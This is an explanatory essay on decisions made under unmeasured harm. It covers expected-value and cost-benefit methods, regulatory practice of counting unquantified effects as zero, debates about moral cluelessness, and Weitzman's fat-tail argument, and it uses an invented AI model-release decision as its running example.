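# Decision-making under unmeasured harm: scenario-based analysis and expected-value analysis that counts unknown harms as zero

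## What it means to decide without data on a harm

Some decisions have to be made without an estimate of one of their possible consequences. An AI developer that has finished training a model may face such a decision. It can publish the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can copy, run and alter it. This is called an open-weight release, and the developer cannot undo it. The developer can instead keep the model on its own servers and give limited groups access that it can later withdraw, which is called staged access. Or it can withhold the model altogether. The developer has forecasts of revenue and cost for each option. For one possible harm to other people, however, it has no record of past cases, no estimate in money and perhaps only a rough idea of what the harm would look like.

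An unmeasured harm is a possible harm whose probability, size or monetary value nobody has estimated. Analysts who add up the consequences of each option often leave such a harm out, which is called zero-counting because the total is the same as if the harm were worth nothing. People who use scenario and participatory methods instead suppose that the harm is real and ask which option would still be acceptable. Much of the writing on this problem predates the current AI industry and concerns flood defences, climate policy and economic forecasting.

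### Expected value and cost-benefit analysis

The expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For an option *a* and a list of possible states of the world *s*:

EV(a) = Σₛ p(s) × v(a, s)

Here p(s) is the probability of state *s*, and v(a, s) is the value of the outcome if the decision maker picks *a* and the state is *s*. A 10 percent chance of losing $10 has an expected value of −$1, the same as losing $1 for certain. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank working paper (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014), uses this example to explain that a risk-neutral person sees no difference between the two, while many people will pay disproportionately more to avoid a large loss.

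Cost-benefit analysis ranks options by total benefits minus total costs, usually in money. Analysts put a monetary value on each consequence, including lives saved and damage to ecosystems, and convert later sums into present ones:

NPV(a) = Σₜ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

NPV stands for net present value, Bₜ and Cₜ are the option's benefits and costs in year *t*, and *r* is the discount rate, which makes later benefits and costs count for less. A project passes if its NPV is above zero. When benefits and costs are uncertain, analysts usually enter their expected values, so the first formula supplies the inputs to the second.

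Kalra and colleagues analyze a proposed system to protect New Orleans against category 5 hurricanes, the strongest class. Building and running it would cost about $20 billion. A category 5 storm has a yearly probability of about 1 in 500 and would cause about $25 billion of loss, including $5 billion for deaths. The expected benefit is $1.3 billion at a discount rate of 7 percent and $6 billion at 3 percent, so the project fails the cost-benefit test at both rates. (These totals work only if damages grow with the economy by about 3 percent a year, a term that appears in a later formula in the same paper.) If climate change and sinking land make such floods five times as frequent over the century, which is within the bounds of the estimates the paper relies on, the benefit at 3 percent rises to $23 billion and the project passes. If the damage is also counted more fully, as at least $60 billion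 instead of the insurers' figure for direct losses, the benefit at 3 percent is $46 billion. The project still fails at 7 percent, even with both changes. Only the inputs differ between these results, and the formula never included the side effects of drawing more people and business into the protected area.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty, deep uncertainty and unawareness

Most later writers on missing probabilities start from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight made in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). The chance of throwing a six can be calculated from the shape of the die. An insurer can't calculate the chance that a building will burn from first principles, but can estimate it by counting fires among many similar buildings. Knight used the word "risk" only for measurable cases like these.

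A manufacturer who is considering enlarging a factory has to rely on judgment, because the decision is nearly unique and there are too few similar ones to tabulate. This situation, in which people can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, is now called Knightian uncertainty. Knight acknowledged that it differs only in degree from cases where the probabilities can be measured, since people can always find cases to count if they define "similar" loosely enough. The developer of a new AI model, for example, could count the harms that followed earlier releases, but that count would provide little evidence about harms from abilities the earlier models lacked.

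In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. People who have to act anyway, he wrote, behave as though they had a list of advantages and disadvantages, "each multiplied by its appropriate probability, waiting to be summed". That sum is an expected value, and Keynes objected that people often only pretend to know its inputs.

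Milton Friedman denied that such cases exist. He rejected Knight's distinction on the ground that we may treat people as if they assigned every conceivable event a numerical probability, which their choices reveal. If he was right, the developer's harm has a probability, even though nobody has written it down. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, grants that choices reveal subjective probabilities but replies that this settles very little. An observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, yet the dogs may still be facing real uncertainty. He adds an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which a political scientist could supply a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it. Both sides therefore accept that probabilities can be obtained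 from people, but they disagree about whether those probabilities should influence decisions.

Sunstein sees no basis for putting the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within fifty years at 10 percent rather than 20, 40 or 60. He concedes that such pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation. Officials more often face what he calls bounded uncertainty, where they can say, for instance, that the probability of a catastrophe is between 1 and 10 percent but nothing more exact. Even bounded uncertainty can leave the decision unsettled, because for a harm of fixed size, the expected loss at the top of that range is ten times the loss at the bottom, a difference that can easily change which option looks best.

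Deep uncertainty is a wider term than Knightian uncertainty. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, applies it where the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the model that links their actions to consequences or the probabilities of the model's main inputs. An earlier definition, by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, also covered disagreement over how to value the outcomes. Kalra and colleagues treat deep and Knightian uncertainty as the same thing, but this hides a useful difference. The manufacturer may know how a factory makes money and lack only the probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, the parties may also disagree about how actions lead to consequences. Kalra and colleagues give the example of rainfall in Africa at the end of this century, where some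 climate projections show a much wetter future and others a much drier one for the same region. A planner who averaged them would prepare for a small change that none of these projections shows.

Unawareness means not having thought of a possible outcome at all, so it is missing from the list of outcomes considered. In the 1970s, forecasters projected American energy use to 2000, with uncertainty bands, from a century of data in which energy use and national income had risen together. Kalra and colleagues recount that nearly all the projections were far too high, because the 1973 oil shock set off changes in technology, behaviour and policy that the old relationship did not reflect. Knight had allowed for events like this, which were so unexpected by anyone that he hesitated to call them errors of judgment.

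Many writers call this situation "ignorance", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Stirling, in *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise*, uses the word where people can define neither the outcomes nor their likelihoods, so that risk assessment techniques by definition do not apply. *Back to WHAT?*, a paper on research ethics during the Covid-19 pandemic, uses it where people know only some of the possible outcomes. This is probably nearer to the developer's situation, since a developer can usually list some harms and be fairly sure that the list is incomplete. The classification can also change with time. According to *Rethinking Disease Preparedness*, people may treat a disease as a manageable risk at one moment and face ignorance about the same disease at another, whether or not they admit it. Sunstein notes that learning can turn ignorance into uncertainty and uncertainty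 into risk, which is one argument for waiting. However, the lack of information that makes waiting attractive also makes it hard to estimate what would be lost by waiting.

### No probability, no size or price, no description

These distinctions describe what people know. For someone filling in the expected-value formula it is more practical to ask which entry is blank.

The probability p(s) may be the only value missing. Engineers can describe a flooded New Orleans and roughly estimate the damage, but they cannot get the probability of a category 5 hurricane in a future climate entirely from the historical record when that climate has no past equivalent.

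The value v(a, s) may be blank even when the probability is close to certain. An analyst may be sure that a shoreline development will destroy a coastal habitat but have no market price for the benefits the habitat provided to people nearby. The size of a harm and its price can also be missing independently of each other. For example, two people may agree on the number of deaths, which is the size, but disagree on the sum of money assigned to each death, which is the price.

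The description of an outcome may be missing, and then there is no state *s* to which an analyst can assign a probability or a value. An analyst can see that p(s) is blank, but can complete the sum without noticing that an undescribed outcome is missing from it. A vague description causes a related problem. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a methods document for the European Food Safety Authority, distinguishes assessors who lack the evidence to put a number on a well-defined quantity from assessors who have not managed to define the quantity. In the latter case the uncertainty is "literally unquantifiable". More data may help the assessors who lack evidence. But if a developer worries that a model could damage public trust, more data will not help until someone settles what would count as damage.

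### Agreeing on assumptions and agreeing on decisions

An analyst doing a conventional cost-benefit analysis has to deal with every missing value before ranking the options. Kalra and colleagues call this an "agree-on-assumptions" process, in which the parties agree on the inputs and the analysts then calculate the ranking. Its strength is that the answer is unambiguous if everyone accepts the inputs. When the inputs are disputed, parties who can foresee the result have a reason to push for assumptions that favour the option they already wanted, and an effect is easy to drop if the parties can't agree on a figure for it.

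Scenario methods test options before the parties have agreed on assumptions, a process that Kalra and colleagues call "agree-on-decisions". A scenario is a description of a future, used to test options without claiming that it is likely. Analysts test each option in many scenarios, and the parties then look for one they can all accept, possibly for different reasons. Kalra and colleagues give the example of choosing between mobile and centralised clinics to vaccinate children as cheaply as possible. Planners could first agree on where families live and what travel costs them, then calculate the cost per vaccination for each kind of clinic. With a scenario method, they would instead calculate that cost under a wide range of settlement patterns and travel costs, and choose the kind of clinic that is cheaper in most of them. Robust Decision Making (RDM), the best-known computerised version,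 uses hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions.

Scenario analysts can keep much of cost-benefit analysis. Lempert divides the conventional method into four components: monetary values, the test that benefits should exceed costs, the treatment of uncertainty as a single known probability distribution, and a process in which experts give finished rankings to decision makers. He thinks the first two can stay, but the other two cause problems when uncertainty is deep. Participatory methods mainly change the last component. Affected people or members of the public help to name, describe or weigh the consequences, instead of commenting on a ranking that experts have already made. Lempert describes RDM as "deliberation with analysis", in which the parties discuss their aims and options, analysts calculate, and the parties then revise what they asked for. This process is most relevant to harms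 that no one has yet described, because a computer can vary only the factors that someone has put into the model.

Neither approach produces the missing data, and somebody still has to judge which futures are plausible enough to include. The claim that agreement is easier in this order also comes from advocates. Lempert helped develop RDM and is an author of all three works cited here in its favour.

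### An invented example

The following decision and all its numbers are invented. A developer chooses between open-weight release (A), staged access (B) and withholding (C). The measured net benefit includes everything the developer's analysts could count, relative to withholding, so it is zero for C. The unmeasured harm is what A or B would add relative to withholding. It may be absent, moderate or severe, and the developer has no probability for any of these states. The amounts of harm are assumptions rather than estimates, such as the $80 million that open-weight release would cause in the moderate state. Staged access causes less in each harmful state because the developer can limit who uses the model and can withdraw it.

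| Option ($ million) | Measured net benefit | Harm if none | Harm if moderate | Harm if severe | Net result if none | Net result if moderate | Net result if severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open-weight release | 90 | 0 | 80 | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | −910 |
| B: staged access | 65 | 0 | 15 | 100 | 65 | 50 | −35 |
| C: withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each net result is the measured net benefit minus the harm in that state. A is best if there is no harm, B if the harm is moderate, and C if it is severe.

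An analyst who counts the unmeasured harm as zero uses only the first column of figures. The totals are $90 million for A, $65 million for B and $0 for C, the same as the net results if the harm did not exist. The analyst therefore picks A, the open-weight release, which is $25 million ahead of B.

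## How an unmeasured harm becomes zero in a cost-benefit analysis

Nothing in expected-value theory tells an analyst to count an unmeasured harm as zero. The sum runs over every possible state of the world, so the full expected value of an option has a measured part and an unmeasured part:

EV(a) = M(a) − E[H(a)]

Here M(a) is the measured net benefit of option *a*, and E[H(a)] is the expected cost of the unmeasured harm. An analyst who counts this harm as zero reports M(a) alone. Since a harm can't have a negative cost, its expected cost is zero only if the harm is impossible. The reported total is therefore correct only in that case, and the analyst has no information about the harm to show that it holds.

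The omission does not affect the ranking if the harm would be about the same under every option. But in the invented example, open-weight release causes $65 million more harm than staged access in the moderate state and $900 million more in the severe one.

Zero-counting therefore comes from how people carry out the analysis, and US regulation provides a long public record of it. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty*, trace the practice to a 1981 order by President Reagan that required most agencies to do a cost-benefit analysis of any rule with an economic impact of at least $100 million a year. Agencies usually write such rules to prevent a harm, so the analysis counts preventing that harm as a benefit of the rule. Regulators use the term "unquantified benefit" for what the developer would call an unmeasured harm. Counting this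 benefit as zero makes the rule look worse and doing nothing look better.

### What the guidance asks for

The official instructions are against counting unmeasured harms as zero. Executive Order 12866, which has governed regulatory analysis since 1993, defines costs and benefits to include those that are hard to quantify "but nevertheless essential to consider". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, explains how to apply the order in its guidance, Circular A-4. *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019) quotes a warning from the 2003 version that cost-benefit analysis "can even be misleading" when important effects have no monetary estimate.

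The 2003 version also covers cases where the science is too uncertain to estimate how likely each outcome is. An agency may then present several scenarios without numerical likelihoods, along with any information that helps readers judge which is most likely. If the uncertainty has a large effect on the conclusion, the agency should consider more research before it issues the rule. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, objects that OMB doesn't explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results. An agency could follow the guidance by presenting three scenarios and calculating net benefits from the middle one.

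In November 2023, OMB replaced the 2003 text with a much-revised *Circular A-4* (2023), which repeated the 1993 order's language on effects that are hard to quantify. In the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), issued on January 31, 2025, President Trump told OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, though Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, puts the rescission in January. OMB appears not to have issued another version since, which leaves the 2003 text in force in late 2026.

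Neither the order nor the circular has much legal force. Masur and Posner explain that private parties cannot enforce the executive orders in court, and that the White House can waive the cost-benefit standard when it wants to.

### How often effects go unquantified

Masur and Posner collected all 106 major rules that federal agencies issued from 2010 through 2013. The agencies fully quantified costs and benefits in two of them. In another 48, they quantified part of each and acknowledged that the figures were incomplete. The remaining 56 rules lacked any figure for costs, benefits or both: 36 had none for benefits only, nine had none for costs only and 11 had none for either. Benefits, which include prevented harms, were therefore left without a figure more than twice as often as costs (47 rules compared with 20).

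A more recent count is harder to interpret. A 2025 OMB report to Congress covered 30 major rules from fiscal 2023, excluding those that mainly move federal money from one group to another. According to The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, 36.7 percent of these rules (11 of 30) "did not quantify either costs or benefits". The phrase could mean that each of the 11 lacked at least one of the two figures, or that each lacked both. If it means at least one, agencies did better than in 2010–2013, when 53 percent of rules had such a gap. If it means both, they did much worse, since only 10 percent of the earlier rules lacked both. The two samples also differ in which rules they include, so the figures do not establish a trend.

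Counts like these do not show whether the missing effects were large enough to matter. Sinden came closer to showing this by examining 45 cost-benefit analyses that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prepared for major rules between 2002 and 2015. In 80 percent of them, the EPA left out at least one kind of benefit for lack of data to quantify it, even though the agency itself had described that benefit as actually or potentially "important", "significant" or "substantial". She chose the EPA because people usually consider it the best agency at cost-benefit analysis.

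Sinden disagrees with Masur and Posner about why this happens. Her main explanation is that the data often do not exist, and she concludes that agencies writing environmental rules can rarely do the formal analysis that the executive orders call for. Masur and Posner accept that data are often missing. They note that an agency may not know whether a rule will change what people do, as when schools serve apples and children throw them away, or may know the effect but have no market price for it, as with a child's self-esteem. But they think agencies could at least partly quantify the effects in most cases, and they suspect that some prefer not to. An official who publishes a rough estimate has to defend it against companies with their own estimates, and a rule that fails its agency's own cost-benefit test is embarrassing and may be vulnerable in court.

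The main disagreement is over whether an expert's guess based on little data is worth including in the analysis. Masur and Posner would let agencies guess and require them to revise their guesses later, while Sinden would rely more on standards that agencies can set with the information they have.

### Described in words, absent from the total

An unmeasured harm most often becomes zero when an agency describes it in the text of its analysis, sometimes over many pages, but gives it no figure. Readers then take the total, which leaves the harm out, as the result.

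The economist Robert Hahn did this openly in a well-known study of 136 regulations, assigning zero benefits to dozens of them because the agencies had given no monetary value. These included rules that required double hulls on oil tankers and protected farm workers from toxic pesticides. Masur and Posner describe how he treated a 1995 rule on waste incinerators. The EPA had priced the reductions in particles, acid gases and nitrogen oxides, but lacked the data to price the reductions in dioxin, cadmium, mercury and lead, all known to be dangerous when swallowed. Hahn counted those unpriced benefits as zero, partly because he thought any other figure would be arbitrary. The law professor Richard Parker replied that they were clearly not zero.

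The case that reached the Supreme Court was a 2011 EPA rule on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. The EPA put the cost at $9.6 billion a year and the benefits of cutting mercury at about $5 million, a ratio of 1,920 to one. That $5 million covered a single effect. As Sinden explains, it was the loss of IQ in children whose mothers, while pregnant, had eaten fish that people caught for recreation in US waters. It left out:

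- fish from commercial catches and from foreign waters, which accounted for most of pregnant women's exposure;
- IQ losses in everyone else, and other effects on the nervous system;
- possible damage to the heart, the immune system and genes;
- all harm to wildlife and ecosystems;
- every toxic pollutant other than mercury.

The EPA discussed many of these effects at length and cited studies of them, but gave none of them a dollar value.

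In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the EPA because the agency had decided to regulate power plants without first considering the cost. The case therefore did not establish that unquantified benefits are worth nothing. But Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, said it would not be rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for "a few dollars in health or environmental benefits", which comes close to treating the $5 million in quantified benefits as the whole benefit.

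Masur and Posner call the missing dollar values "fatal to the regulation", which is probably too strong, given the Court's legal reason. The opinion also records that the equipment that removes mercury removes other pollutants, including fine particles. When the EPA added those effects, its estimate of the quantified benefits rose to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year, though it had not relied on that figure in deciding to regulate. Depending on which effects were counted, the rule's costs were either almost 2,000 times its quantified benefits or well below them.

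### Extreme outcomes outside the model

A harm can also be counted as zero because the analyst's model leaves it out. Farber's main example is climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, reports a "very likely" range of warming but says that warming above that range cannot be ruled out. It also describes the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet as deeply uncertain once warming passes 3°C. An economist might run a damage model only on the very likely range and leave out the ice sheet because nobody can give the probability of its collapse. The average damage would then include no harm from either the higher warming or the collapse.

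Leaving out even a rare outcome can greatly change the average. Suppose a policy has a 99 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage and a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion. The expected damage is about $6 billion (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 500). An analyst who ignores outcomes above the 99th percentile would report $1 billion.

This route is harder to notice than the first because the analysis includes some of the harm. If the AI developer's model stopped at moderate harm, open-weight release would show a gain of either $90 million or $10 million, and the loss of $910 million would not appear. Farber worries that a desire for rigor leads analysts to give catastrophes little attention, because they are the hardest outcomes to model.

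### Untested hazards and studies that find nothing

An untested hazard may have no estimate to put in the model. To add up the risk from several chemicals, a risk assessor needs to estimate how toxic each one is, and a chemical without an estimate adds nothing to the sum. *Science and Decisions* (2009), a National Research Council report, criticised the EPA for treating inadequately tested chemicals, with few exceptions, as if they posed no risk that called for regulation. A manufacturer can therefore lower a product's calculated risk by replacing a well-studied chemical with an unstudied one, even if the new chemical is more dangerous.

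The Department of Homeland Security had a similar gap when it limited the living organisms that ships may discharge with their ballast water. Masur and Posner report that it estimated annual costs of $92 million and benefits of $141 million to $240 million. The estimate left out most of the benefits, because scientists did not know how likely the organisms were to invade US waters or how much damage they would do. The rule passed because the estimated benefits alone exceeded the costs. If they had been half as large, the rule could have failed because the other benefits were not counted.

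People also arrive at zero by reading "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm". How much a study that finds nothing should reassure anyone depends on its chance of finding the harm if the harm is real. Call that chance *d*, and assume that the study never raises a false alarm. Then:

odds of harm after the study = odds before × (1 − d)

Even odds fall to 1 to 10 if *d* is 90 percent, but only to 9 to 10 if *d* is 10 percent. If nobody has looked, *d* is zero and the odds don't change.

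Even a good search leaves some risk. Suppose a product goes through 300 independent trials without an accident. If the true accident rate were 1 in 100, a clean record would still occur about 5 percent of the time, so the trials do not firmly rule out that rate. This hardly matters if an accident costs a few dollars, but if it costs $1 billion, a 1 percent chance of one has an expected cost of $10 million.

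When the Department of Agriculture changed the school lunch program to reflect new research on diet, it estimated a cost of $3.189 billion but gave no figure for the benefits. According to Masur and Posner, the department had no empirical basis for estimating the effect on obesity and other health problems. An analyst who follows Hahn's practice would count those benefits as zero, just as if the department had found that better lunches do not improve health.

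### Who has to prove the harm

Counting a missing number as zero puts whoever has to supply it at a disadvantage. In US rulemaking this is usually the agency that wants to prevent the harm, and it tends to have the worse data. Masur and Posner describe most cost estimates as straightforward accounting, using figures that industry, government and academics have already collected. Benefits are often harder to estimate. Hahn defended entering zero partly because it gives agencies an incentive to produce better numbers. Masur and Posner reply that an incentive is pointless where the information is impossible or too expensive to get.

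Courts have sometimes rejected an agency's failure to quantify an effect. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that the highway safety agency had acted arbitrarily by putting no monetary value on reductions in greenhouse gas emissions, although Masur and Posner call such rulings rare. Courts have also required estimates of costs. The Securities and Exchange Commission once argued that it could not determine the cost of a new rule because it could not reliably predict how mutual funds would comply. In a ruling quoted by The Regulatory Review, the court said the commission had to work out the economic effects "as best it can" and "hazard a guess" if necessary.

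### Removing a value that already exists

All of these routes start from missing data, but an agency can also withdraw a figure it has already published. Sinden gives an example from 2017, when the EPA was preparing to repeal a rule that protected wetlands. In its new analysis, the EPA reclassified previously quantified benefits as unquantifiable. This cut the estimated benefits by 85 to 90 percent, so the monetary benefits no longer exceeded the costs.

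The EPA has recently gone further and stopped giving a monetary value to the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two of the main air pollutants. For decades agencies had put a monetary value on preventing deaths using the value of a statistical life, which economists derive largely from the extra pay that workers accept for riskier jobs. For example, if 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 for an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they accept $10 million for one expected death. An agency can then multiply the number of deaths a rule would prevent by that value.

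Caroline Cecot, a law professor and former president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, criticises the official reasons in The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*. By her account, the administration points to general uncertainty about the estimates. An EPA spokeswoman said the agency was "still considering" the health effects and that "dollars and cents don't define" their worth. Cecot replies that the administration offered no new scientific evidence and identified no flaw in the existing research. She quotes the economist Alan Krupnick, who points out that costs are uncertain too, and Susan Dudley, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under George W. Bush and thinks uncertainty is no reason to stop quantifying health effects altogether.

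The critics have the stronger argument. The costs of these rules remain in dollars, so only the benefits lose their figures, even if it is reasonable to doubt that money captures the worth of a life. An agency that distrusts a single estimate can publish a range. The change could also greatly alter results, because reductions in fine particles supplied much of the $37 billion to $90 billion in benefits in the mercury case. Without a monetary value for those reductions, the rule's costs would again have appeared to far exceed its benefits.

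### Using unquantified benefits to rescue a rule

An agency can also make the opposite error to zero-counting. It can approve a rule whose measured costs exceed its measured benefits by asserting that the unquantified benefits make up the difference, when it has no way of knowing whether they do. Masur and Posner suspect that agencies make both errors, and so regulate too much in some cases and too little in others.

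Their data contain few clear cases in which unquantified benefits made a failing rule pass. Of the 48 rules with partial figures on both sides, 44 had measured benefits above measured costs. These rules passed without their unquantified benefits, though counting those benefits might have justified stricter rules. Masur and Posner make this point about the Obama administration's plan to cut carbon dioxide from power plants, which showed net benefits of $49 billion to $84 billion even though the EPA left out many health and environmental effects. Measured costs exceeded measured benefits for the other four rules, but in three of those cases the agency acted because a statute required it to. One of the three, a rule requiring more flying hours for airline pilots, had costs of $312.7 million and benefits of $23 million.

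The 36 rules with no benefit figure leave more room for the error. The Justice Department, for example, estimated that its rules to prevent rape in prisons would cost $468.5 million a year. It had a monetary value for each rape avoided but no estimate of how many the rules would prevent. The rules may well be worth that much, but without that estimate the analysis can't show whether they are.

Describing the benefit more strongly does not solve this. Parker, who defended the incinerator rule against Hahn, faulted the EPA for never explaining whether current emissions of dioxin and heavy metals posed a significant risk, or how much of that risk came from incinerators. Masur and Posner add that if the agency had just called the risk "significant", the affected companies could fairly have asked how it knew. The AI developer's staff would face the same question if they recommended withholding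 the model because the unmeasured harm was "serious", since that word would support withholding equally well whether the measured benefit was $90 million or $9 billion.

Opponents of regulation can use unquantified benefits in this way too. Cecot notes that a recent OMB memo encouraged agencies to emphasise hard-to-quantify benefits of deregulation.

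## Whether counting unknown harms as zero can be justified

In most of the cases described so far, unknown harms were counted as zero because data were missing or because officials did so by habit. An analyst can also choose zero deliberately, and the best argument for doing so comes from a debate in moral philosophy about the distant effects of ordinary actions. Two other arguments are more practical. One is that if unmeasured harms counted, anyone could block any proposal by naming one. The other is that restrictions also cause harms that nobody has measured.

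### Unknown effects that balance out

James Lenman started the debate in 2000 with an attack on consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, retells Lenman's example of a doctor who, many centuries ago, saves the life of a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Small acts can have large effects too. A driver who delays other people by a few seconds can cause a couple to conceive slightly later and have a different child, whose choices change other lives. Lenman concluded that consequentialists have no idea what they ought to do, because the effects they can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

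The defence of counting unknown harms as zero comes from Greaves's reply to Lenman in *Cluelessness* (2016). Greaves first rejects the idea that good and bad surprises actually cancel out. If each of *n* independent effects is worth +1 or −1 with equal chance, the average distance of their sum from zero grows with the square root of *n*. It is about 8 for 100 effects and about 80 for 10,000. The real total is therefore probably large, but nobody can tell whether it is positive or negative.

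It is the expected value that comes to zero. Suppose the distant effect is an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, with a cost of L. For every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to this dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If *q* is the probability of each story, the dictator changes the expected value of helping, compared with not helping, by:

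q × (−L) − q × (−L) = 0

The size of L makes no difference. If all the unforeseeable effects are like this, the foreseeable ones alone determine which act has the higher expected value.

This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, under which people should assign equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no more evidence for one than for another. Lenman rejects the principle, and its general form leads to contradictions. Greaves gives the example of drawing a book from a shelf when you know only that each cover has a single colour. The probability of red is one half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one tenth if you divide them into ten colours. Sunstein also objects that people who lack information about probabilities have no reason to think they are equal.

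Greaves replies that only the unrestricted principle fails. People reasonably give an unfamiliar coin a one-half chance of landing heads, and statisticians make similar assumptions when they interpret medical trials. She admits that nobody knows exactly how to state the restricted version. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) takes a similar position, that practical reasoning requires the principle even though we cannot defend it independently. The old lady is a good case for applying the principle because the two stories differ only in which act comes first.

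### Mixed evidence is not balanced evidence

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's "simple" cluelessness. In "complex" cluelessness, people have some reasons to think that one option's unforeseen consequences tend to be better, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators rank it highly because it prevents deaths among children under five. But preventing these deaths also affects population size, and some critics worry that outside funding reduces the pressure on governments to provide health care. These effects could be larger than the measured benefit, and there are serious arguments about whether they are good or bad. The principle of indifference does not justify counting them as zero, because the arguments that the world has too many people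 are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few.

The AI developer could easily be in this position. Security researchers might use an open-weight model to find and repair software flaws, while criminals might use it to exploit them. Suppose, as an addition to the invented example, that open-weight release brings either $65 million more in unmeasured benefits than staged access or $65 million more in unmeasured harm. If *p* is the probability of harm, the expected advantage of open-weight release in millions of dollars is:

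25 + 65(1 − p) − 65p = 90 − 130p

At a probability of 50 percent, the open-weight release is ahead by $25 million, the same result the analyst gets by leaving the unmeasured effects out. At 20 percent it is ahead by $64 million, and at 80 percent staged access is ahead by $14 million. If the evidence does not rule out any of these probabilities, the analyst does not know which option is better, yet counting the unmeasured effects as zero would still favor the open-weight release. Greaves considers using a set of probabilities instead of a single one to represent this situation. Under the most permissive rule she discusses, the developer may choose either option, because neither is better for every probability in the set.

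*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between the two kinds of cluelessness fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. If so, we could no longer safely count unknown harms as zero even in the simple cases.

Chappell defends ignoring unknowable effects without using the principle of indifference. He argues that if we have no idea what an effect will be, it gives us no reason for or against any option, so we should act on the reasons we can see until someone offers a better estimate. He accepts that total uncertainty differs from knowing that an effect is zero, but he thinks the difference should make us more uneasy and keener to learn more, and need not change how we rank options. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops a formal theory from the related intuition that people should set aside consequences they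 are clueless about.

These are the closest philosophical defences of counting unknown harms as zero, but they cover fewer harms than an analyst might hope. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if one option clearly makes it more likely, even if it is very unlikely under both. People often know the direction of a harm without knowing its size. The EPA could not say how much illness the dioxin from waste incinerators caused, but it had no reason to think that cutting dioxin would make people sicker. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for consequentialists*, uses statistical theory to argue against Lenman that we have good reason to believe some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others.

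### How balanced uncertainty can still have a cost

Even if exposure to a hazard is as likely to be above its average as below it, the damage may not balance. Suppose that damage is the square of exposure, and that exposure is either 0 or 2 with equal chance. The average exposure is 1, and the damage at that exposure is 1² = 1. But the expected damage is:

½ × 0² + ½ × 2² = 2

An analyst who enters the average exposure therefore reports half the expected damage. For squared damage, the general formula is:

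E[X²] = (E[X])² + Var(X)

Here X is exposure and Var(X) is its variance (the average squared distance from the mean), which is 1 in this case. The same thing happens when the average is zero. Suppose a project is equally likely to make a lake one unit more acidic or one unit less acidic than suits its fish, and damage is the square of the change. The average change is zero, but the expected damage is 1.

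Uncertainty about exposure raises expected damage when damage is convex, meaning that each additional unit of exposure does more damage than the one before. A hospital may cope with ten extra patients but run out of beds with a hundred. If each additional unit does less damage, uncertainty lowers expected damage. For example, if damage is the square root of exposure, and exposure is equally likely to be 0 or 2, expected damage is about 0.7, compared with 1 at the average exposure. An analyst therefore needs some reason to think that damage accelerates before concluding that uncertainty raises it. This doesn't contradict Greaves, whose paired stories are equal in value and not just in exposure, but it means that "it could go either way" is not enough to justify counting an unknown harm as zero.

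### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that uncertainty about extreme losses can dominate a cost-benefit analysis. He assumes that growth in future consumption, the goods and services people will have, follows a bell curve with a known average. If economists also knew the spread of the curve, extreme losses would be so improbable that their expected cost would be finite. But economists have to estimate the spread from limited data and cannot rule out that it is much larger than it looks. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a "fat tail", in which the probability of extreme losses shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the losses get larger.

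Weitzman then multiplies these probabilities by the value of an extra unit of consumption, which rises steeply as people approach destitution. If *x* is the fall in the logarithm of consumption, the calculation for large losses looks like this:

∫ e^(ηx) × x^(−m) dx = ∞

The coefficient η measures aversion to risk. When η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much. More data and prior knowledge raise the exponent *m*, which makes the probability fall faster. But an exponential eventually outgrows any power of *x*, so the sum is infinite for any finite amount of data. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up an unlimited amount today to secure one more unit of future consumption.

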